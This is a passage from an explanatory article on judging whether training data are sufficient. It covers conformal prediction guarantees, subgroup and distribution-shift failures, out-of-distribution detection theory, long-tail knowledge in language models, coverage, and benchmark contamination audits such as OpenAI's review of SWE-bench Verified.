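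The guarantee holds if the new case comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases, because its score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking. The probability that it is among the lowest 901 is 901/1,001, or just over 90%. For a particular calibration set of 1,000 cases, the true rate will typically be between 88% and 92%.

The guarantee holds even for a terrible model, but its sets have to be larger. The 90% rate therefore doesn't show that the training data are sufficient. The size of the sets is more informative, although noise and missing data can both enlarge them.

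### Subgroups and new hospitals

The conformal guarantee is an average over all cases. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, the prediction sets always contain the right answer for 90% of people and never for the other 10%, which still gives an overall rate of 90%.

This happens to a lesser degree in practice. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested four conformal methods on images that several people had labelled, so the spread of labels showed how ambiguous each image was. On one collection, MiceBone, the sets contained the right answer about 90% of the time overall, but only 74% to 79% of individual images reached the 90% target. No method can guarantee the chosen rate for each input without further assumptions.

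The guarantee also no longer holds when the source of cases changes, because a new case is then not equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Suppose the classifier's sets contain the right answer for 92% of patients imaged standing and 72% of those imaged at the bedside. The average is 90% at hospitals A and B, where 10% of images are taken at the bedside, but 82% at hospital C, where 50% are. The table compares these results with those of two remedies, using invented figures.

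| Method | Standing | Bedside | Average at A and B | Average at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 92% | 72% | 90% | 82% |
| Calibration cases weighted to match C | 96% | 84% | 95% | 90% |
| Separate thresholds for standing and bedside | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The weighted version weights each calibration case by how common its kind is at C relative to the calibration data, and q is the score at or below which 90% of the total weight falls. This restores the average at C but not the rate for each group. The uneven weights again reduce precision, so the 1,000 cases provide about as much information as 360 equally weighted cases.

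Separate thresholds restore the rate for both groups, so they work for any mix of the two. But only 100 of the 1,000 calibration cases come from the bedside, so the true rate for that group could easily be anywhere from 84% to 95%.

Both remedies fail if bedside images or diagnoses at C differ from those at A and B, or if the calibration cases include no children.

Angelopoulos and Bates describe a version for gradual change that gives recent cases more weight. In their temperature-forecasting example, it recovered quickly after an abrupt change in the data. But it needs a steady supply of correct answers, which take longer to get for most diagnoses than for weather forecasts.

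### Judging, collecting and declining

A developer can find where data are thin by sorting images from C by age and machine, then comparing the average disagreement, distance and set size in each group. A group that scores high may need more data. If its disagreement falls after the developer adds more images of that kind and retrains, the data were probably thin. Hofman and colleagues show this pattern in a data stream whose inputs suddenly moved to a new region. Estimated epistemic uncertainty rose briefly and then fell as the model learned, while estimated noise stayed high.

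Choosing individual examples to label is harder. In tests on two tabular data sets, models started with 1,000 labelled records and gained 1,000 more in each of ten rounds. Most methods of measuring uncertainty did no better than an ordinary network trained on randomly chosen records. None beat the simple rule of labelling the records for which an ordinary network's two most probable answers were closest in probability.

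Ensembles did better on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, but mainly because averaging several models improves predictions. Total uncertainty was at least as good a guide as epistemic uncertainty alone, contrary to what theory suggests. Hofman and colleagues think this may be because noise is high near class boundaries, where a new label is informative.

In use, the classifier can decline to answer when its uncertainty is high and refer the image to a radiologist. If the classifier is wrong on 3% of images, and the most uncertain 10% of images contain half of its errors, referring that 10% leaves an error rate of 1.7% on the rest. An elaborate method may add little here, because Hofman and colleagues found that on ImageNet the confidence of a single ordinary network was highly competitive with more complex measures of uncertainty.

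### Confident errors on unfamiliar data

Referral protects patients only if the classifier is uncertain when it is wrong, and uncertainty is a less reliable sign of error on unfamiliar data. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compared ensembles with a single network and two alternatives that need less computation than ensembles, using CIFAR-10. Ensembles did best on every test, and gave a photograph of a house number a higher uncertainty than a familiar photograph about 92% of the time. But on severely corrupted images, the ensembles' accuracy was about 58%, and their confidence differed from their accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that ensembles had little benefit for networks that process graphs, such as maps of links between users, on either familiar or shifted data.

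A model can become more confident as inputs move away from the training data. A simple classifier adds up an input's features to get a score s and gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A score of 2.2 gives 90%. Multiplying every feature by ten raises the score to 22, and the implied chance of error falls below one in a billion. Many neural networks behave similarly far from their data because they consist of straight-line pieces.

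Li and colleagues tested 14 models trained on ImageNet. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, measures based on the models' outputs also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. They argue that a classifier's uncertainty reflects which of its known classes fits an image best, rather than whether the image is unfamiliar, and a photograph of something outside those classes may fit one of them very well. The measures can also mistake familiar photographs for unfamiliar ones when they contain several objects, because more than one label is right.

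More data can make this problem worse. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier on growing numbers of images of aircraft, dogs and trucks, its epistemic uncertainty shrank and it became worse at detecting unfamiliar images. Extra images of adults could make copies of the pneumonia classifier agree about images of children without making their predictions correct. Low disagreement would then suggest that the training data are sufficient, even though they still contain no images of children.

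Training the model to be uncertain on examples of unfamiliar images improves detection of most new classes. However, in one experiment this training lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes, which the model should have recognised.

### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

Estimates of noise and epistemic uncertainty are often nearly the same measurement. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) calculated both estimates for 12 methods, including ensembles, on ImageNet and found rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 between them. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, but they estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

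Using a different method for each kind of uncertainty seems more promising. When Mucsányi and colleagues used Mahalanobis distance to estimate epistemic uncertainty and an ordinary network's output to estimate noise, the two estimates had a correlation of only 0.15. Mahalanobis distance also detected corrupted images best, but they had tuned it on corruptions of the same severity, and it was no longer ahead at the next severity level.

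Another difficulty is that estimated epistemic uncertainty can vanish as networks grow, according to *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026). On the positive side, *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trained separate parts of a model to predict its reducible errors and the ambiguity of labels. This greatly reduced the correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks, but the method requires data on how much human labellers disagree, which many developers don't have.

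Researchers do not agree on what epistemic uncertainty includes. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) divide a model's expected error into three parts: the noise, the spread of the true patterns that the data still allow, and the gap between the model's prediction and the best one possible from those data. They tested 17 methods for estimating uncertainty on partly artificial data, for which they could calculate the right values. Most methods' estimates followed the spread alone more closely than the spread and the gap combined. A model too simple for its task can therefore have low estimated uncertainty and still be badly wrong.

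### When detection cannot be learned

Some of these failures have no general solution. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies detectors trained only on familiar inputs. It defines detection as learnable if a detector's error approaches that of the best available rule as the training set grows, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources considered.

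They prove that detection is not learnable when those sources can be anything, because the two may overlap. Suppose some X-rays of adults and teenagers look identical, and the detector trains only on adults. Its training data are the same whether teenagers will make up 1% or 99% of later patients. It should accept the ambiguous images in the first case and reject them in the second, so no detector can be close to the best in both.

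Detection can be unlearnable even without overlap, because any training set leaves gaps, and an input that falls in one could be a rare familiar case or an unfamiliar one. The theorem covers detectors that choose from a set of rules of limited richness, if there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept and every input is rejected by at least one rule. For standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital X-rays meet this condition, but there are 256^1,000,000 possible million-pixel images with 256 shades of grey, so the exception is of little practical help.

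The theorems rule out a detector that works everywhere, but particular detectors can still succeed. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection is learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than some known distance τ from every possible familiar one. The detector accepts an input only if it lies within τ of a training example, so it never accepts an unfamiliar input. It wrongly rejects familiar inputs that are farther than τ from every training example, but their share, which is the missing mass measured by distance, shrinks as the training set grows.

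A developer who has only adult X-rays cannot check whether the features of children's X-rays differ enough from those of adults for the detector to flag them. Even a small sample of children's X-rays would make this check possible.

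## Language models trained on web-scale text

A general-purpose language model is trained on trillions of words, mostly copied from the web. Nobody has read all of this text, and outsiders often cannot search it. By contrast, the maker of the pneumonia classifier knows which hospitals supplied its images and can find out what the next hospital's patients are like.

Language models also have open-ended uses. The same model may get questions about a drug dose in Amharic, a county's planning rules and a bug in an obscure program, so there is no operational design domain to divide into cells. Nobody knows in advance how common each kind of question will be, so there is no target distribution to compare with the data. And because the training text may include the test questions, a high score may partly reflect memorization.

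An organization that uses the model for one purpose can avoid much of this difficulty. For example, a hospital that wants it to draft discharge letters can test it on a random sample of the hospital's own unpublished cases and measure the failure rate, whatever text the model was trained on. Judging the model's reliability in general is harder, and most of the evidence comes from models whose training text is public.

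### How often a fact appears

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's accuracy on a question depends on the number of relevant documents in its training text. They counted those documents in three steps:

1. Run software over the training text that recognises people, places and other entities, and record which documents mention each one.
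2. For each test question, identify the main entity in the question and the main entity in the answer.
3. Count the documents that mention both.

The researchers counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. These counts are rough. In a sample of 300 documents the researchers checked by hand, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. At that rate, about three of every ten documents counted give the answer.

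BLOOM, a 2022 model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions that had about ten relevant documents in its training data, and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000. But no particular number of documents was enough for every model. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the 176-billion-parameter model was over four times as accurate as a BLOOM model with 560 million parameters.

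On another set of questions, people were most accurate on the ones with the fewest relevant documents, which is some evidence that questions about rare facts aren't simply harder. But these people had the necessary Wikipedia text in front of them, so their accuracy is better evidence that the questions were clearly worded than that the facts were easy to remember.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether the relevant documents caused the accuracy. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the web collection C4, deleted every document relevant to a selection of questions, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few. The deletion removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also trained for fewer steps, which may explain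 a small part of the drop.

Adding more web text may not help much with rare facts, because different collections tend to lack the same ones. Across five collections, the counts of relevant documents had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Kandpal and colleagues also extrapolated from the BLOOM models and estimated that answering questions about rare facts well might take a quadrillion parameters. That figure depends on the models and training methods of 2022, so it is a poor guide to current models.

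The same pattern appears in models that combine text and images. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested 34 of these models, including CLIP, which matches pictures with descriptions, and Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures. They counted how often each of 4,029 concepts, such as "goldfish" or "brushing teeth", appeared in both a training picture and its caption. Performance on a concept rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in its frequency. If going from 100 to 1,000 examples adds 10 points, the next 10 points require another 9,000 examples, and the 10 after that require another 90,000.

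Common concepts might also have more training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures. To check this, the researchers took a collection of 200 million pictures and removed the 50 million most similar to the test sets. A model trained on the rest still did better on common concepts.

### Rare knowledge

Gaps in rare knowledge affect some users much more than others. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of the research, identify four main kinds:

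- **Languages and dialects.** Models do much worse in languages such as Amharic and Sepedi, and often fail on reasoning problems in African American Vernacular English that they solve in standard English.
- **Cultures.** Models rank American holidays by popularity more accurately than holidays in sub-Saharan Africa or South-East Asia.
- **Specialist fields.** In one study, open-source models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt described the relevant signs. Models that do well on bar exams often invent local statutes.
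- **Periods.** Models lack events after their training data ends, and know less about history that few modern web pages discuss.

An average score can easily hide such failures, because a test made up mostly of English questions about well-known subjects contains very few of these cases.

A model can give a wrong answer about a rare subject even when its training text contained the information. The software that splits text into tokens may break a word from a rare language into many fragments, which makes the word harder to learn. The settings for generating text may also exclude the right word because the model gives it a low probability.

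*LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tests a model on words it could have learned from its training data. The researchers generated pairs of sentences such as "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea", then swapped the two nouns to make two wrong sentences. A model passes if it gives the correct sentences higher probabilities. To check that a pair was fair, they replaced one noun with the invented word "blick" and showed a much larger model a single training sentence containing "blick". They kept the pair only if the larger model could work out where "blick" belonged, and repeated the check for the other noun.

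Of the 16 small models tested, half were trained on 10 million words and half on 100 million. Across this test and two tests of grammar, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on rare words than on frequent ones for the models trained on 10 million words, and 16 points lower for those trained on 100 million. The training text contained enough information for the larger model but not for the small ones, so whether data are sufficient depends partly on the model. The rest of the text also matters, because models learned a word better from the same number of occurrences when it was part of the larger collection.

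### When the training text contains nearly every test word

Checking that each word in a test occurs at least once in the training text is a very weak way to predict how well a model will do on that test. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, used the same method to train models with 3.36 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens from each of three web collections. ARC-Easy tests school science, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose which of several sentences best continues a description.

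| Training text | ARC-Easy words seen | ARC-Easy mismatch | ARC-Easy score | HellaSwag words seen | HellaSwag mismatch | HellaSwag score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 99.99% | 11.19 bits | 73.7% | 99.95% | 11.21 bits | 46.6% |
| DCLM | 99.99% | 11.55 | 70.2% | 99.96% | 11.06 | 48.5% |
| C4 | 99.98% | 11.65 | 60.8% | 99.95% | 11.04 | 49.0% |

The three collections contained practically all the words in ARC-Easy, but the scores differed by 13 points. (The study calls these percentages shares of the test's vocabulary, but the counts beside them are so large that they seem to include every repetition of a word. In 5% samples of two of the collections, 94% to 96% of the distinct words in groups of tests appeared at least once.)

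The mismatch in the table is the unigram cross-entropy,

UCE = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w),

where Q(w) is the share of the test's words that are w, P(w) is its share of the training text, and the sum covers every word in the test. Suppose "photosynthesis" makes up one in 1,000 of the test's words. It adds 0.01 bits if it is equally common in the training text, and 0.02 bits if it makes up only one in a million words there. A check for words seen at least once would give the same result in both cases.

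A lower mismatch went with a higher score on all ten tests in the comparison. No collection was best for everything, as C4's results show. FineWeb-Edu's makers selected educational pages, so it differs from C4 in more than word frequencies, and the comparison cannot show that those frequencies caused the difference in scores.

Kim and colleagues selected the 20% of documents in DCLM whose words best matched seven tests, then trained a model on them without changing the total number of training tokens. In one matched comparison, the model's average score on those tests rose by 4.1 points, and 3.4 points of that gain remained after they removed documents that overlapped with the test questions. This kind of selection did not consistently improve the average score on four other tests. A developer who chooses training text to resemble a benchmark may therefore raise the score without making the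 model much better at anything else.

Word frequencies omit a lot of information, including word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same frequencies. Ranking the collections by the mismatch gave the wrong order on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English.

### Can word counts predict individual errors?

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested whether sequences of words are more informative. They studied RedPajama, a family of models with a public training set of 1.3 trillion tokens. They counted how often sequences of up to five tokens from each question and from the model's answers occurred in that training set.

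To make such counts practical, they built a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in the alphabetical order of what follows it. To find a phrase, the software repeatedly halves the part of the list it has to search, so it needs only about 40 steps for 1.3 trillion tokens.

The counts added little information beyond the probabilities that the model gave its own answers. On trivia questions, where half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, a simple classifier using only those probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers with 77.3% accuracy. Adding the counts raised this to 78.1%, well within the variation between runs. On another set of questions, the same kind of classifier improved from 59% to 73%, but a single cutoff on the model's probabilities reached 64%, and the results varied greatly between runs. The classifier with counts also used the model's probability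 for the question itself, so the counts may not account for all of the improvement.

These results are compatible with those of Kandpal and colleagues. Frequency strongly affects average accuracy over thousands of questions, but BLOOM still got many questions about common facts wrong, so a user who knows that a fact is common still knows little about whether a particular answer is right. Also, some very common answers were stock phrases that the model produced when it was wrong.

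### Coverage and later training

In 2025, two groups used the phrase "coverage principle" for different ideas. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study whether a model's initial training on text has prepared it for later training on particular tasks. Their coverage profile is

Cov_N = P[π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N].

Here x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from the training distribution, π(y|x) is its probability under that distribution, and π̂(y|x) is its probability under the model. The profile measures how often the model makes a response at least N times less likely than it is in the data. Despite the name, a smaller value is better.

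Suppose a solution has a probability of 20% in the training distribution but only 0.1% under the model. The ratio is 200, so the solution counts against the model when N is 100 but not when N is 1,000. This matters for best-of-N sampling, in which a developer generates N answers and a checker picks the best. The model has about a 10% chance of producing the solution at least once in 100 attempts, and about a 63% chance in 1,000.

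Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed. Average loss, which scaling laws usually predict, can be a worse guide because rare but good answers have little effect on it. In an experiment on a graph-reasoning task, the model's overall fit to the training distribution kept improving during training while its coverage sometimes got worse. They also prove that ordinary next-token training can produce good coverage even for long answers, for which a developer judging by average loss would expect to need an impractical number of attempts.

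The proofs assume that the training text contains good answers to the task with a reasonable probability. If it doesn't, there is little reason to expect good coverage. Later training by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, probably has the same limitation, because a model that almost never produces a right answer is almost never rewarded. Researchers understand this case less well than best-of-N sampling.

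Nobody can calculate the coverage profile for real web text, because π is unknown. A developer can instead generate many answers to each problem and check how often at least one is right. If 1,000 attempts at a problem all fail, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the chance of success per attempt. That suggests the model will have difficulty learning to solve the problem in later training, though the failures could be due to the model rather than the data.

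### Training small models on known data

The other coverage principle concerns combinations of things a model has learned. Suppose Anna's mother and Ben's boss are the same person, who is never named in the training data. The data give the same city for Anna's mother and Ben's boss, so a learner could infer that the two descriptions are interchangeable. If it then learns that Ben's boss is a dentist, it can answer that Anna's mother is a dentist, even though that fact appears in no training example.

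Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, call a new question covered if substitutions of this kind connect it to a training example. They also count the shared contexts that support each substitution. If Anna's mother and Ben's boss have the same city, age and employer in the data, the count is three.

To remove other clues, they replaced people and facts with 50 symbols and filled two lookup tables at random. The model had to look up a pair of symbols in the first table, then look up the result paired with a third symbol in the second table. They trained small versions of GPT-2 from scratch on examples that used 70% of the entries in each table.

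On questions that needed an entry missing from the training data, accuracy stayed at about 2%, the same as guessing among 50 symbols. The model could not do better, because the entries were random and nothing in the data could reveal a missing one. With 5,000 training examples, at least one shared context already covered every test question that used familiar entries, but a single context was not enough in practice. Even with 10,000 examples, the model learned questions with little evidence much more slowly than those with a lot, and still did worse on them after extensive training.

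Making the models about 20 times larger did not change how quickly the data requirement grew with the number of symbols. Training the models to write out the intermediate result reduced the data needed. However, when one symbol affected the answer in two ways, the models still had to see nearly all possible combinations.

These experiments do not show that large language models are limited to substitution. Chang and colleagues deliberately removed opportunities to use general properties, such as the fact that 3 + 5 equals 5 + 3, or to apply the same operation in several places. They accept that models can do both, and they note that modern models seem to do far more than pattern matching alone would allow.

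*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) studies a different kind of novelty, in which a model must combine familiar operations to perform a new task. It argues that operations with varied properties are more realistic than random lookup tables because the steps in a computer program, for example, are not arbitrary. It still treats coverage of the individual operations as necessary for success. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what counts as coverage, and the small experiments cannot show how far a model trained on trillions of words can generalize.

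### Finding test questions in the training text

If the training text is public, evaluators usually check for contamination by searching it for long word sequences from the test. Kim and colleagues searched for 13-word sequences in samples of up to a million documents from each of four collections. Nine of their 12 tests had matches for fewer than 0.3% of items in every sample. The highest share was 11.25%, for the reading test BoolQ in text from FineWeb-Edu.

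Text that appears in both a test and the training data does not always include the answer. BoolQ, for example, supplies a passage with each question, and a model may have been trained on the passage without the yes-or-no answer. Finding no matches doesn't prove that the test was absent from the training data, because the search covered only a sample and would miss translated or reworded questions.

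If the training text is secret, an outsider can check whether it included a test item by giving the model part of the item and asking for the rest. A long, exact reproduction is strong evidence that the item was in the training text, but failure to reproduce it is only weak evidence that it wasn't.

OpenAI found both contamination and faulty questions when it audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that developers had widely used to compare models. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February 2026, at least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

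- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests tried to import a function by name, so a program without a function of that name failed.
- Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description didn't mention. One described a single fault, but its tests checked the repair of three.

The audited problems were not a random sample, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. It represents 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. A model that failed all of these would score at most 83.6%, however good it was at programming. According to OpenAI, the best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so little room remained for improvement through better programming.

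OpenAI also found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce the original human-written fix for at least some problems. The problems come from public software projects, which many model developers use as training text. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but a replacement for a contaminated test can still be flawed. *Separating signal from noise*, a later OpenAI audit, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too.

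### Altered and newly written tests

An evaluator can change the names and numbers in existing questions or write new ones. Altered questions are easy to make and can expose memorisation directly. If a problem about 12 apples becomes one about 17 and the model still gives the answer for 12, it has probably memorised the original. New questions are a stronger test, but making them as hard as the originals is difficult, as the rebuilt ImageNet test set showed.

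An older model can help separate difficulty from contamination. Suppose a new model scores 90% on the public questions and 78% on new ones, while a model trained before either set came out scores 60% and 57%. The new questions seem to be about three points harder, so contamination could explain roughly nine points of the new model's 12-point drop. The estimate is rough because a difference in difficulty may affect weak and strong models differently.

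Even a sentence that never occurs in the training text may be made of familiar parts. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) used the infini-gram search index to select sentences absent from their models' training text, then tried to predict the probability that each model gave to a word in each sentence. Three things explained up to 98% of the variation in these probabilities: how common the word was, how often it followed the preceding few words, and how similar its meaning was to that of the words before it.

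Removing exact copies therefore makes a test new only in a narrow sense. However, the largest model in this study had 12 billion parameters, and the study measured the probabilities of ordinary words rather than success on difficult problems. A small part of the variation might matter a lot for reasoning.

### What an outsider can check

Open collections allow outsiders to do checks that they can only approximate for a secret one.

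| Question | With the training text | With only the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a fact occur? | Search for it and count the documents | Estimate from a public web collection |
| Did training include a test item? | Search for long word sequences | Ask the model to complete the item, or compare scores on new items |
| Did certain documents cause an ability? | Remove them and train a second model | No direct test |
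| Does the model sometimes find the right answer? | Generate many answers and check them | Generate many answers and check them |

Estimating frequency from another collection is reasonable for ordinary web knowledge because web collections closely resemble each other. Kandpal and colleagues did this for OpenAI's GPT-3 by scaling up counts from OpenWebText, but put the results in an appendix because the estimates were uncertain. The method does not account for licensed books, private documents or text generated by another model. It also misses the examples developers use in later training, which can change how the model answers.

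Normally, only the developer can search the training text, check how its filters affected particular languages or subjects, and retrain the model with documents removed. The developer may also have records of what users ask, which could supply the missing target distribution, at least for current users. But searching for a fact requires guessing how documents express it, so even the developer cannot simply list what the text lacks.

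### Retrieval and tools

Many systems now supplement what the model learned in training with retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant ones to the prompt. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval greatly reduced the dependence on training frequency when the search found a relevant document, though a mild dependence remained.

The evaluator then has to check whether the collection contains the answer, whether the search finds it, and whether the model uses it correctly. If the collection contains the answer to 95% of questions, the search finds it for 90% of those, and the model then answers 95% of those correctly, the system answers about 81% of all questions correctly through retrieval. The evaluator can measure each rate separately, and can inspect a hospital's collection of guidelines far more easily than trillions of words of training text.

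Retrieval does not replace everything a model learns in training. When Algayres and colleagues added retrieval-like help to their small models' prompts, nearly all the models got better at the meaning of rare words, but not at their grammar. The models that missed rare diseases even when the prompt included the relevant signs similarly struggled to use the information they were given.

Tools also change what a model needs to learn from its training data. A model with a calculator needs fewer examples of long division, but it has to recognise when to use the calculator and enter the right numbers. Web access can contaminate a test, even one published after the model's training ended, because the model can look up the answers. The evaluator therefore has to block the pages that contain them or check what the model searched for.
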